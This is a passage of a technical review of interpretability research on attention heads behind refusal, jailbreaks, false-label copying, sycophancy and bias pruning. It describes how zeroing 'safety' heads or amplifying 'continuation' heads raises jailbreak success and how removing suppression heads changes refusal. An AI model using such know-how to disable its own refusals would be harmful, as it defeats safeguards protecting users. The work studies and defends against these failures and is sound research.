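$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(o_h(x_i^{\text{refused}}) - o_h(x_i^{\text{control}})\big)\cdot \hat d ,$$

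where $\hat d$ is a refusal direction scaled to length one.

| Study | Requests used to score heads | Heads removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Harmful only | Up to 200, chosen anew for each request | More harmful answers, then incoherent text near 200 |
| Yin and colleagues | Harmful only | 3% of heads | Attack success rate below 10% |
| Son and colleagues | Refused questions and matched controls | Top 10 for knowledge refusals, top 5 for the shared direction | Smaller projection onto the direction than after removing random heads |

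None of the three studies reports a benchmark of general ability for a model with the selected heads removed. The benchmark results they do report are for retrained models.

Huang and colleagues' method finds the direction $r$ by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, but it scores heads using harmful requests alone. A head that writes the same amount along $r$ for harmful and harmless requests can therefore still rank high.

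Huang and colleagues also found that jailbreak prompts, which are requests rewritten to get past a model's refusals, lowered the combined score of the top eight heads in Llama-2, although at least one head scored higher under one of the attacks. They interpret the drop as the attacks bypassing the safety heads. But the attack prompts differ from the original requests in length and wording, so this isn't a matched comparison.

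Their retraining experiment is more informative about redundancy. They fine-tuned the models on refusals while switching off a random half of the heads, to force refusal to spread over more of them. Removing heads then increased harmful answers much more slowly, while MMLU scores hardly changed (from 46.4 to 45.6 in Llama-2). Training therefore affects how many heads refusal depends on, so a list of safety heads describes only the trained model it came from.

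In the reasoning models that Yin and colleagues studied, the probe's refusal score often stayed high through the chain of thought, then fell sharply at the template tokens that close it. They call this drop the refusal cliff. Removing the suppression heads raised the score at those tokens, and the models produced fewer harmful answers.

General damage would make the intervention look more successful here, because a model that can no longer write a competent answer gives few harmful ones. Yin and colleagues kept the size of the outputs stable to prevent collapse, and limited the answer-writing tests to 1 and 3 per cent of heads because removing more might cause collapse. These precautions make gibberish less likely, but the model must also bring content forward from its chain of thought to write an answer, and heads at the closing template are well placed to do this. If the selected heads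 also carry ordinary content, removing them could prevent harmful answers without restoring an intention to refuse. Harmless reasoning problems whose answers depend on the preceding thoughts would test whether they do.

The probe's examples were also not matched by topic. Its examples of refusal came from AdvBench's harmful requests, and its examples of compliance came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The probe reached over 95 per cent accuracy on validation data, but differences in topic could account for part of that accuracy. A drop in its score may therefore reflect a change of topic as the model finishes thinking. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the drop is absent in better-aligned models.

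### Refusing a dangerous question and an unanswerable one

Son and colleagues used the closest matching of the three. Each of their 213 items contains four prompts. In one item, a prompt asks for the phone number of a character in an invented novel, which the model can't know, and another asks for a named neighbour's number, which it shouldn't give. The two controls ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office. The researchers kept only items on which all six of their models refused and answered as intended. This gives a clean comparison but excludes borderline requests on which models disagree.

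The directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals were strongly aligned, with a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 (1 would mean identical directions). A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their controls also separated knowledge refusals from theirs with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50. Son and colleagues propose that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason in its last layers.

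A head that writes along a refusal direction may therefore be a general refusal head, which contributes just as much when the model declines to invent a phone number. Calling it a safety head would overstate its specificity even if it had no role in copying or fluency. A search that uses only harmful and harmless requests can't reveal this, because the only refusals in the data are safety refusals.

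The head ablations support part of the account. Removing the top five heads for the shared direction reduced the projection onto it more than removing random heads did, over 20 random draws, but the experiment did not measure the number of refusals. Adding the directions to the residual stream raised refusal rates on the controls, strongly in Llama and weakly in Gemma. This shows that the directions affect behaviour, but not that these heads are responsible. In Gemma, removing the heads selected for knowledge refusals also shifted the projection for safety requests, the opposite way from what was expected.

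Most contrasts compare harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered, so the model's recognition of harm and its decision to refuse change together. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) separates the two by using harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the instruction, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, not by whether the model refused it. A standard contrast could therefore select both heads that carry a harm signal and heads that carry a decision to refuse.

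Ranking by what a head writes can also overlook upstream heads, as may have happened with head 2-26 in Llama-2. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) found, in three models, an intermediate-layer "gate" head that triggers later "amplifier" heads. Knocking out the gate suppressed most of the later contributions that Frank tested. Frank found the gates by swapping activations between runs, and describes them as triggers rather than complete refusal mechanisms.

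### Carrying the word or carrying the harm

The most thorough test based on one-word pairs comes from Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*. They used 51 pairs, such as requests to make a "bomb" or a "model" from everyday items, in six chat models. Their "detection heads" are those whose attention from the final token to the differing word increases most when the word is harmful:

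$$D_h = \text{average over pairs of}\;\big[a_{T,s}(x_{\text{harm}}) - a_{T,s}(x_{\text{safe}})\big],$$

where $T$ is the final token and $s$ the position of the differing word. Their "refusal heads" write along a refusal direction while the model answers.

Chu and colleagues swapped only the detection heads' outputs between matched runs and measured how much of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution this reproduced or removed. In five of the models, inserting the harmful run's outputs into the neutral run reproduced 39 to 71 per cent of the difference, while inserting the neutral run's outputs into the harmful run removed 20 to 35 per cent. In Llama-3 the figures were 18.2 and 0.7 per cent. Adding the signal had a larger effect than removing it, as with Arditi and colleagues' six heads.

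The swap makes it very unlikely that detection and refusal heads merely respond to the same earlier cause. Chu and colleagues also zeroed equal numbers of random heads in ten draws, which barely affected the refusal heads. Neither result shows what information the detection heads carry. A detection head could be a previous-token head that writes "bomb" into the next position, or a concept copier that brings the word's meaning to the end of the prompt. On the neutral request, it would perform the same operation on "model". Its output would differ between the runs, so it would pass the contrast. Swapping that output would deliver "bomb" to whichever later component recognises bombs as dangerous.

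There is some evidence that heads can pass on a refusal signal without treating it specially. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, added refusal directions to three models and froze every attention score at its value without the addition. The steering lost only 8.83 per cent of its effect, so what the heads copied from the positions they already attended to was enough to change the answer. Because they added the direction at every token position, it was present wherever a head attended. In an ordinary harmful request the signal starts at particular words, so where heads attend probably matters more.

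A control that varies the word and the harm separately would distinguish the two roles. The following invented requests show the design.

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a bomb | Tell me how to make a bomb | Tell me who invented the atomic bomb |
| Does not | Tell me how to get into my neighbour's flat unseen | Tell me how to make a pie |

The experimenter would patch the candidate heads' outputs from each request into a new harmless one and record the rise in refusal score, $E$. The effect of the word and the effect of the harm are then

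$$E_{\text{word}} = E(\text{bomb, harmless}) - E(\text{no bomb, harmless}),$$
$$E_{\text{harm}} = E(\text{bomb, harmful}) - E(\text{bomb, harmless}).$$

If the heads carry the word, the question about the inventor should trigger refusals almost as well as the request for instructions. If they carry information about harm, the request about the neighbour's flat should trigger refusals and the question about the inventor should not.

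*PatchBench* (2026), which tests whether repairs to a model cause unwanted refusals, already contains prompts suited to this comparison. For each harmful prompt, it generates five harmless prompts that reuse the alarming words, five harmless prompts that keep the structure of the request, and 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases and translations. These rewordings help distinguish a head that passes along one particular word, which should lose its effect when the word changes, from a head that responds to the harm, which should keep its effect.

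The donor request brings its own content into the patched run, so the experimenter also needs to vary the donor or average over several. In a study of repeated names, *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaces heads' outputs with an average over control prompts, since a single donor could insert a competing name and create a misleading improvement. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses donors that follow the same rule with entirely different tokens, so any remaining effect can't depend on the tokens themselves.

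Chu and colleagues came close to controlling for wording by measuring their heads on OR-Bench, a set of safe prompts written to look harmful. In Llama-2, the detection heads' contribution to the refusal direction averaged 0.065 on harmful prompts and 0.017 on these lookalikes. In Qwen3, the averages were 0.276 and 0.082. The lookalikes evidently activate the heads less than real harmful requests do, which is evidence against the heads simply responding to alarming vocabulary. But the lookalikes don't reuse the harmful prompts' words, so the difference could still come from the particular words in each set.

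In Llama-2, the refusal heads' signal was nearly the same on the lookalikes (0.145) as on plainly neutral prompts (0.148), yet the unmodified model refused 69.4 per cent of a sample of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. Unless the two samples differed greatly, many of Llama-2's mistaken refusals don't depend on the signal that Chu and colleagues measured at the end of the prompt, and the account doesn't explain them.

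Even heads that passed the word control might only forward a harm signal that an earlier component had computed. They would mediate refusal, but they could be general-purpose heads that carry whatever information is at a given position. Testing them on harmless text would help check this. Feucht and colleagues score copying causally, by patching a head's output from a prompt that contains a multi-token word and measuring whether the word's later tokens become more likely. They have computed these scores for Llama-2-7B, the base of the chat model in which Arditi and colleagues found their six heads, so a first comparison between refusal heads and copying heads would need little new work.

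## When copying and continuing text are part of the harmful behaviour

Some harmful answers copy or continue earlier text. A model may repeat a false claim from its prompt or continue in the direction a jailbreak has set. The heads that copy and continue text then mediate the harm, even if they do the same thing on harmless prompts.

### Heads that copy false labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) give an early example in *Overthinking the Truth*. They showed models labelled examples from a classification task, followed by a new item to classify. The example labels were either correct or consistently swapped between classes, so that "tomato" and "garlic" might both be labelled "sport". They tested 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters on 14 datasets covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, logical inference and topic, and on a toy dataset of everyday objects.

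GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, averaged 65.5 per cent accuracy after correct examples and 37.4 per cent after false ones. On tasks with more than two labels, 40 false examples roughly doubled how often it chose the swapped label, so the model was imitating the examples rather than guessing.

The imitation happens late in the network. Halawi and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream after each layer, to see what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. In GPT-J, accuracy with correct and false examples was similar until about layer 13, then diverged. Zeroing all the attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy on the false prompts to 47.6 per cent, while zeroing the feed-forward blocks in those layers raised it only to 38.0 per cent.

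To find the heads responsible, they used a variant of the prefix-matching score:

$$\text{PM}^{h} = \sum_{i:\ \text{same class}} a^{(h)}_{x,\,y_i} \;-\; \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i:\ \text{other class}} a^{(h)}_{x,\,y_i},$$

where $a^{(h)}_{x,y_i}$ is the head's attention from the new item $x$ to the label $y_i$ of example $i$, and $L$ is the number of labels. If the new item is "beet", a high-scoring head attends to the labels that follow "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". The usual induction score requires the same token to recur, whereas this one requires only an item of the same class.

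The researchers calculated the score only on the toy dataset, then zeroed GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1 per cent of the total, and tested the model on all 14 real datasets. The gap between accuracy after correct examples and accuracy after false ones shrank by an average of 38.9 per cent, and accuracy after correct examples fell by 1.26 points. Zeroing five random heads barely improved accuracy after false examples and sometimes widened the gap.

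The gap between accuracy after correct examples and accuracy after false ones can also shrink because the former falls. On Ethos, a hate-speech dataset, the gap shrank by 28.6 per cent, but accuracy after correct examples also dropped by 6.0 points. The average drop was 1.26 points, which could explain only about a twentieth of a 28-point gap. Most of the improvement must therefore come from more right answers after false examples, which a damaged model would be unlikely to produce.

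The random-head comparison is less reliable in a milder version of the test, where only half the example labels were false. Removing the five chosen heads narrowed the gap by 15.1 per cent on average, while removing random heads widened it by 16.5 per cent. Nearly all of that widening comes from a single dataset on which the gap more than tripled, presumably because the gap was small initially.

Halawi and colleagues also passed each head's output through the logit lens. The five heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. They therefore had evidence of both matching and copying.

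Halawi and colleagues called these "false induction heads", but "false" describes the labels in the prompt. The same heads may well copy correct labels when the examples are correct. Copying would then make little difference, because the model has usually reached the right answer by the middle layers, and this would explain why removing the heads reduced accuracy so little. They computed the attention score only on prompts with false labels, so they didn't test whether the heads also copy correct ones.

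*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) describes a test for heads that seem to stop a model from repeating false statements. The experimenter replaces the false statement in the prompt with a true one and strengthens the heads. If the heads act only against falsehoods, the model's answers should change little. If they act against copying in general, the model should become worse at repeating the truth. In 62.3 per cent of the original sentences, the subject already contained the correct answer, so the heads might have been copying it from there. The researchers therefore analysed those sentences separately.

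### What later studies found

Later work has shown that heads of this kind can copy rules as well as labels. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* gave models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by a new sum. With 16 such examples, Gemma-2 9B continued the pattern 86 per cent of the time. The researchers traced the "+1" to six heads that read the earlier answers. When they replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from a run on ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary answer every time, so the replacement had removed the rule without damaging the model's ability to add. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

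The six heads also contribute to useful tasks. Replacing their outputs reduced accuracy on a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet and on base-8 addition. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* therefore warns that zeroing false induction heads to make a model more truthful could also remove useful abilities. The warning is reasonable, but it is an extrapolation because the experiments didn't include the five heads in GPT-J. Measuring classification accuracy after correct examples wouldn't detect such a loss.

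It is also less clear now that "induction" is the right word for those five heads, although they contribute to the imitation either way. Yin and Steinhardt found most induction heads in the early-middle layers and function-vector heads slightly deeper, while false induction heads are concentrated in later layers. A function-vector head could pass both of the 2023 tests. It probably reads the example labels too, and if it carried the rule "vegetables count as sports", it would raise the false label's score. Computing the standard induction and function-vector scores for the five heads would help settle which kind they are.

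### Safety heads and continuation heads

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* applies a similar idea to harmful requests. It studies a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue text, mainly in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and proposes that two groups of heads have competing effects on the answer.

The researchers first ranked heads by path patching, a form of activation patching. Writing $P_{\text{clean}}$ for the next-token probabilities on a prompt that the model refuses and $P_{\text{jail}}$ for those on the jailbreak version, they computed

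$$\Delta_{\text{patch}} = D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{jail}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}}).$$

They interpret a high value to mean that patching the head moves the model back towards refusing. This makes sense if they copied the head's activation from the clean run into the jailbreak run. However, the paper describes copying in the opposite direction, which would give the highest possible score to a head with no effect. This may only be a slip in the description, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to resolve it.

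They then zeroed each of the ten top-ranked heads under the jailbreak. If the attack success rate rose, they called the head a safety head (27-7, for example), and if it fell, a continuation head (13-17, for example). Finally, they zeroed up to three heads of each kind together, and also multiplied their outputs by five. The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, for three heads.

| Requests | Intact | Safety heads ×5 | Safety heads zeroed | Continuation heads ×5 | Continuation heads zeroed | Random heads zeroed |
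|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0 | 4.4 | 34.0 | 64.2 | 11.2 | 15.6 |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0 | 16.0 | 38.0 | 63.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0 | 16.0 | 75.0 | 92.0 | 44.0 | 58.0 |

All the changes go in the direction the competition account predicts, but amplification is a more independent test than zeroing. The researchers had sorted the heads by how zeroing them changed the attack success rate on the same three sets of requests, so the zeroing results match the prediction partly by definition.

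On AdvBench, amplifying the continuation heads raised the attack success rate by 48.2 points, ten times as much as zeroing them lowered it. The jailbreak succeeded on about 83 of the 520 requests with the model intact and 58 with the three heads zeroed. At their normal strength, the heads were necessary for fewer than a third of the successes. The rest must have had other causes, or other heads must have compensated for the zeroed ones.

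Amplifying a head's output far beyond its usual strength shows what the head can do, which may differ from what it normally does. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, also looked for heads that help jailbreaks succeed. Multiplying the heads' outputs by 0.5, 1.5 or 2 had weak and inconsistent effects, even for heads whose complete removal clearly reduced compliance, so a head's effect at one strength is a poor guide to its effect at another.

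### The cost to general ability

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* reports scores on MMLU and on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, but only for a defence that uses both groups of heads at once. At each step, the defence runs the model three times: unchanged, with the safety heads amplified threefold, and with the continuation heads amplified threefold. It then combines the logits:

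$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}} - z_{\text{continuation}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The control uses random heads in the same formula.

| Model | Version | JailbreakBench ASR | MaliciousInstruct ASR | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Intact | 26.0 | 58.0 | 47.1 | 31.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Chosen heads | 11.0 | 10.0 | 48.1 | 29.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Random heads | 24.0 | 53.0 | 47.1 | 28.8 |
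| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Intact | 36.0 | 68.0 | 74.1 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Chosen heads | 9.0 | 7.0 | 71.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Random heads | 30.0 | 67.0 | 74.0 | 65.1 |

The random-head rows show that the large fall in attack success depends on which heads the defence uses, but that much of the damage to instruction-following does not. Qwen lost 10.9 points on IFEval with the chosen heads and 7.4 with random ones, so combining the three runs seems harmful in itself. The researchers then trained a copy of Qwen to imitate the defended model's answers. The copy scored 71.9 on IFEval and kept attack success at 8 and 5 per cent.

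These scores don't show how zeroing or amplifying only the three continuation heads affects general ability. The defence never removes a head. Its strength, $\alpha$, came from trying several values on JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct, the datasets in the table, so the reported reductions are probably somewhat optimistic.

### What "continuation" has come to mean

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* supports the name "continuation head" by showing that zeroing such a head makes one kind of jailbreak less successful. The name suggests that the head helps the model continue any text, but the paper reports no test of these heads on harmless continuations and no induction or previous-token scores for them.

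A head would meet the definition if it copied from the prompt, kept the answer on its subject, or helped the model follow instructions. So would a head that works directly against refusal, like the "refusal suppression heads" that Yin and colleagues describe in reasoning models. Only some of these kinds of head are general-purpose. In the published examples, amplifying the continuation heads produced fluent text on the requested subject, which is consistent with all of them.

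To examine the safety heads more closely, the researchers varied the heads' strength while asking the models to answer only "Yes" or "No" to whether each request was harmful. In Llama-2, zeroing the heads cut the share of AdvBench requests that the model labelled harmful from 89.0 to 51.5 per cent, while the share of harmless requests labelled harmful stayed at 0.2 per cent. In Qwen2.5, zeroing them changed nothing. The researchers conclude that the heads mainly recognise harm in Llama-2 and mainly carry out refusals in Qwen2.5. Running the same test on the continuation heads would show whether removing them makes the model better at recognising harm.

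An experimenter could test whether the name "continuation" fits these heads by giving the model harmless texts to continue, such as half-finished recipes or lists of travel tips, in the same format as the jailbreak. If zeroing the heads made the model stop or go off topic, the name would be a fair description. If the model continued these texts as well as before and only the harmful answers disappeared, the heads would be more specific to the conflict with refusal than their name implies. Induction scores on random tokens would then show whether copying is part of what they do.

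### Restored refusal or broken writing

When the attack success rate falls after an ablation, the model may have gone back to refusing, or it may no longer be able to write a useful answer. The judge in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, a version of GPT-4, doesn't distinguish these outcomes. It marks an answer as a success only if the answer meaningfully helps with the harmful request. Refusals and harmless alternatives count as failures, and gibberish should too. The answers were also at most 32 tokens long, so a model that took longer to start helping would appear safer.

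Because this judge should count incoherent text as a failed attack, incoherence can't explain why attack success rises in the first table when the safety heads are zeroed or the continuation heads are amplified. It could explain why success falls when the continuation heads are zeroed or the safety heads are amplified. The evidence that zeroing continuation heads restores refusal is therefore weaker than the evidence that zeroing safety heads weakens it.

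Reporting what happened to all the answers would resolve the ambiguity. In this invented example, two ablations lower the success rate by the same amount.

| Out of 100 jailbreak attempts | Harmful answer | Refusal | Fluent but harmless | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 16 | 80 | 4 | 0 |
| Ablation that restores refusal | 11 | 85 | 4 | 0 |
| Ablation that breaks writing | 11 | 78 | 4 | 7 |

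Only the first ablation turns harmful answers into refusals. The researcher should count refusals directly, since subtracting the success rate from 100 would give 89 "refusals" in both cases.

Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, already reports results in this way. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studies "opinion heads", which carry the user's stated opinion through the model. For each ablation it gives three figures: accuracy when the user states no opinion, accuracy when the user states a wrong one, and the share of questions on which the model repeats the wrong opinion. When that share falls, an equal rise in accuracy on questions with a wrong opinion means the model is answering correctly again, while no rise means it is giving other wrong answers.

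Tests on harmless prompts supply the other half of the evidence. Gautam and colleagues chose heads using one set of jailbreak prompts, ablated them, and tested the model on other jailbreak prompts. They also tested the ablated model on ordinary instructions, both alone and inside harmless versions of the jailbreaks' surrounding text. The model complied with fewer harmful requests, while its behaviour on ordinary instructions changed little. They ran this control to check that the ablation hadn't made the model refuse everything, but the result also makes a general inability to answer unlikely. They still call the ablation a coarse edit.

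In related work on toxic text, some interventions also damaged the model's writing. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) tried to make GPT-2 less toxic by constantly adjusting its internal activations, and at the higher strengths nearly all the output was incoherent. *CausalDetox* (2026) compares two ways of ranking heads in Llama-3-8B. Removing heads chosen by one ranking steadily lowered toxicity and kept perplexity stable, while removing 36 heads chosen by the other made perplexity much worse.

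### When exclusion would hide the cause

Yin and Steinhardt excluded copying heads before ranking the rest in their study of few-shot learning. This is useful for finding heads that do something other than copying, and it is often a sensible control when studying where a model recognises harm. But if the aim is to explain why a jailbreak works or why a model repeats a falsehood, the same control can exclude the heads responsible.

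Suppose a jailbreak succeeds on 60 of 100 requests. Zeroing ten heads with high induction scores cuts this to 25, and the model refuses the other 35 requests normally. If a researcher excludes those ten heads in advance, zeroing the best ten of the remaining heads cuts successes only to 55. Reporting both results would show that most of the effect depends on the excluded heads, whereas reporting only the second would suggest that attention heads hardly matter to the attack.

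A head that continues harmful and harmless text equally well gets a low selectivity score, because removing it damages both. The low score is a good reason not to call the head a safety head or delete it from a working model, but it isn't evidence that the head plays no part in the attack.

Researchers can often keep a head and change only the information it carries. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* patches between two runs that differ only in whether the user states an opinion. This replaces the part of the head's output that depends on the opinion and leaves the rest unchanged. The equivalent experiment for continuation heads would replace each head's output on the jailbreak with its output on the refused prompt, then count full refusals. If refusals returned, something in the heads' output on the jailbreak would be helping to cause compliance, whatever else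 those heads do.

Even when a copying head does cause the harmful behaviour, removing it may be a poor remedy. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, studied models that get stuck repeating themselves. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the 3 per cent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores sharply reduced the repetition, and removing random heads also reduced it somewhat. But with the highest-scoring heads removed, the share of repeated patterns in its prompt that the model correctly identified fell by 75 to 77 percentage points on three letter-sequence tasks with ten examples, and the researchers saw broken outputs. Switching off 250 individual neurons in the middle layers also reduced repetition, but lowered pattern recognition on the same tasks by no more than 7 points.

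## Bias and toxicity: protecting fluency heads and adjusting for shared context

Researchers who remove or alter heads to make a model's text less biased or toxic have tried two ways of keeping general-purpose heads out of their rankings. Fairness-aware structured pruning (FASP), a method from December 2023, measures how much a model's prediction of ordinary text depends on each head and spares the heads that matter most. *CausalDetox* instead estimates what the heads have in common, such as a response to the prompt's topic, and adjusts each head's score for it. Neither method tests heads for copying.

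### Scoring each head for bias and for perplexity

FASP takes its measure of bias from HolisticBias, a collection of prompts that describe people from different social groups. The model continues each prompt, and a classifier rates the toxicity of the continuation from 0 to 1. If $T_g$ is the average toxicity for subgroup $g$ and $T_G$ is the average of those averages, then

$$\text{bias} = \sum_{g \in G} |T_G - T_g| .$$

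This bias metric measures differences in toxicity between groups, so a model that was equally toxic about every group would score zero. The score also shrinks when toxicity falls by the same proportion for every group. For example, if three groups have average toxicities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the bias is 0.4. An intervention that halves all three also halves the bias, although the first group still gets five times as much toxicity as the third.

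FASP removes each head in turn and computes two scores, which Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, give as

$$z_{\text{bias}}(h) = \text{bias}_{\Theta} - \text{bias}_{\Theta \setminus h}, \qquad z_{\text{ppl}}(h) = \text{ppl}_{\Theta} - \text{ppl}_{\Theta \setminus h},$$

where $\Theta$ is the intact model and $\Theta \setminus h$ the model without head $h$. A positive $z_{\text{bias}}$ means that removing the head reduces bias. A strongly negative $z_{\text{ppl}}$ means that removing it makes the model much worse at predicting text. FASP protects the share $\gamma$ of heads whose removal raises perplexity most, ranks the others by $z_{\text{bias}}$, and prunes from the top until it has removed a share $\alpha$ of all heads. (Dasu and colleagues describe the perplexity ranking in the reverse order, which would protect the least useful heads. This must be a slip.)

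Here is an invented model with five heads, a perplexity of 20 and a bias of 0.40.

| Head | Perplexity without it | $z_{\text{ppl}}$ | Bias without it | $z_{\text{bias}}$ | FASP with $\gamma = \alpha = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60.0 | −40.0 | 0.22 | 0.18 | Protect |
| B | 26.0 | −6.0 | 0.41 | −0.01 | Protect |
| C | 20.5 | −0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Prune |
| D | 20.2 | −0.2 | 0.36 | 0.04 | Prune |
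| E | 19.9 | +0.1 | 0.42 | −0.02 | Keep |

Head A looks like the main source of bias, so a method based only on bias would remove it first. But the model can barely write without it.

FASP's developers reported that it reduced gender bias by between 8 per cent, in Llama 2, and 39.5 per cent, in one of two GPT-Neo models. Dasu and colleagues reran the method on the same six models, choosing the $\alpha$ that gave each model the lowest bias, and found reductions of 14.5 to 44.6 per cent.

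### What happens without protection

Dasu and colleagues also searched for the set of heads whose removal would minimise bias, without considering perplexity. The table compares that search with FASP, Attention Pruning (their own method), and the best result they saw when randomly pruning up to a fifth of the heads. Each cell gives the bias, followed by the perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

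| Model | Intact | FASP | Attention Pruning | Search on bias alone | Best random pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.428 (65.3) | 0.310 (78.2) | 0.288 (74.9) | 0.275 (211.6) | 0.333 (100.7) |
| GPT-2 | 0.402 (43.6) | 0.270 (58.1) | 0.255 (52.1) | 0.245 (80.7) | 0.292 (56.3) |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.399 (35.6) | 0.221 (47.2) | 0.241 (41.9) | 0.196 (20.2 million) | 0.168 (54.3 million) |
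| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.435 (17.4) | 0.339 (19.4) | 0.285 (18.5) | 0.249 (21.7) | 0.406 (17.4) |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.446 (11.7) | 0.288 (13.2) | 0.264 (13.2) | 0.276 (14.5) | 0.379 (14.6) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.400 (6.8) | 0.342 (6.8) | 0.316 (7.2) | 0.370 (7.5) | 0.377 (9.5) |

GPT-Neo 125M has the two lowest bias figures in the table, but in both cases the model no longer works. Assigning every token the same probability would give a perplexity of about 50,000, so a model with a perplexity of 20 million typically gives the correct token far less probability than a uniform guess would. Dasu and colleagues explain that meaningless text has low bias by default. From the bias column alone, a reader would wrongly conclude that random pruning had found the heads responsible for gender bias in this model.

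However, a broken model can still score as biased. When Dasu and colleagues pruned GPT-Neo 1.3B by the size of its weights, perplexity rose to about 52,000 but bias fell only from 0.435 to 0.384. Ignoring perplexity also doesn't always break the model. In the three largest models, the search on bias alone raised perplexity by between 10% and 25%, perhaps because it could remove only a limited share of the heads.

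In the GPT-2 row, FASP reduced bias by 33 per cent, and the best random pruning reduced it by 27 per cent at a slightly lower perplexity. Taking the best of several random draws is itself a way of selecting heads, so this is a tougher baseline than an average draw. Still, the result suggests that pruning many different sets of heads can lower bias in GPT-2, and that these sets need not contain heads with any special connection to gender. In GPT-J, even a search that minimised perplexity and ignored bias ended with a bias of 0.38, about 15 per cent below the intact model's.

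### Heads that back each other up

FASP scores heads one at a time, and its developers conceded that the effects may not be additive. Suppose two heads do the same job, so that removing either one raises perplexity by 0.2 but removing both raises it by 30. FASP would score each head as dispensable and may prune both. General-purpose functions often have such backups. In Wang's GPT-2-medium experiment, for instance, the model kept copying without its five strongest induction heads.

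Attention Pruning scores whole sets of heads instead. A model with $N$ heads has $2^N$ possible sets, far too many to check, so Dasu and colleagues used simulated annealing. The search starts from a random set $s$, adds or drops one head, and compares the cost

$$\text{cost}(s) = \epsilon \cdot \text{bias}_{\Theta \setminus s} + (1-\epsilon)\cdot \text{ppl}_{\Theta \setminus s}$$

before and after the change. It keeps any change that lowers the cost. If the cost rises by $\Delta E$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta E / T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls over time. Early on, the search can therefore escape from poor solutions, and later it settles.

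Measuring one pruned version of Llama 2 took about 13 minutes, too slow for such a search. Dasu and colleagues therefore measured some 27,000 randomly pruned versions and trained two small neural networks to predict bias and perplexity from the list of removed heads. The networks could evaluate nearly 3,000 sets of heads a second, though collecting the data and training the networks took about 1,900 GPU hours. After the search, they pruned the real model and measured it.

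In four of the six models, this gave lower bias and lower perplexity than FASP. FASP had lower bias in GPT-Neo 125M and lower perplexity in Llama 2. The small networks make errors, and a search that runs for hours may find the sets on which they are wrong. This could explain why, in Llama 2, the search on bias alone found a set with higher bias than the search that also had to keep perplexity down. Dasu and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the run, and suggest that bias and perplexity have a complex relationship in this model.

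Attention Pruning does not protect individual heads. It can remove a general-purpose head as long as the remaining heads keep perplexity low, so its final list of pruned heads mixes those that contribute to bias with those that the model can lose while perplexity stays low.

Pruning for gender bias also reduced measured bias on race, nationality, sexual orientation and age in all six models. Dasu and colleagues present this as a benefit, and it may be for someone who only wants a fairer model, but it is ambiguous evidence about what the heads do. The pruned heads may produce prejudice in general, but pruning may instead have reduced toxicity of every kind or made the models worse at identifying whom the prompt described. The published results include bias and perplexity but not average toxicity, which would help distinguish these explanations.

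### What a perplexity screen lets through

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a serious failure on a few tokens barely changes it. If a share $f$ of the tokens depend on some ability, and losing that ability raises the loss on each of them by $\Delta$, perplexity is multiplied by $e^{f\Delta}$. With $f = 0.02$ and $\Delta = 3$ nats, a perplexity of 20 rises by a factor of about 1.06, to 21.2. In the invented ranking, head C could be the model's main copying head and still fall outside the protected group.

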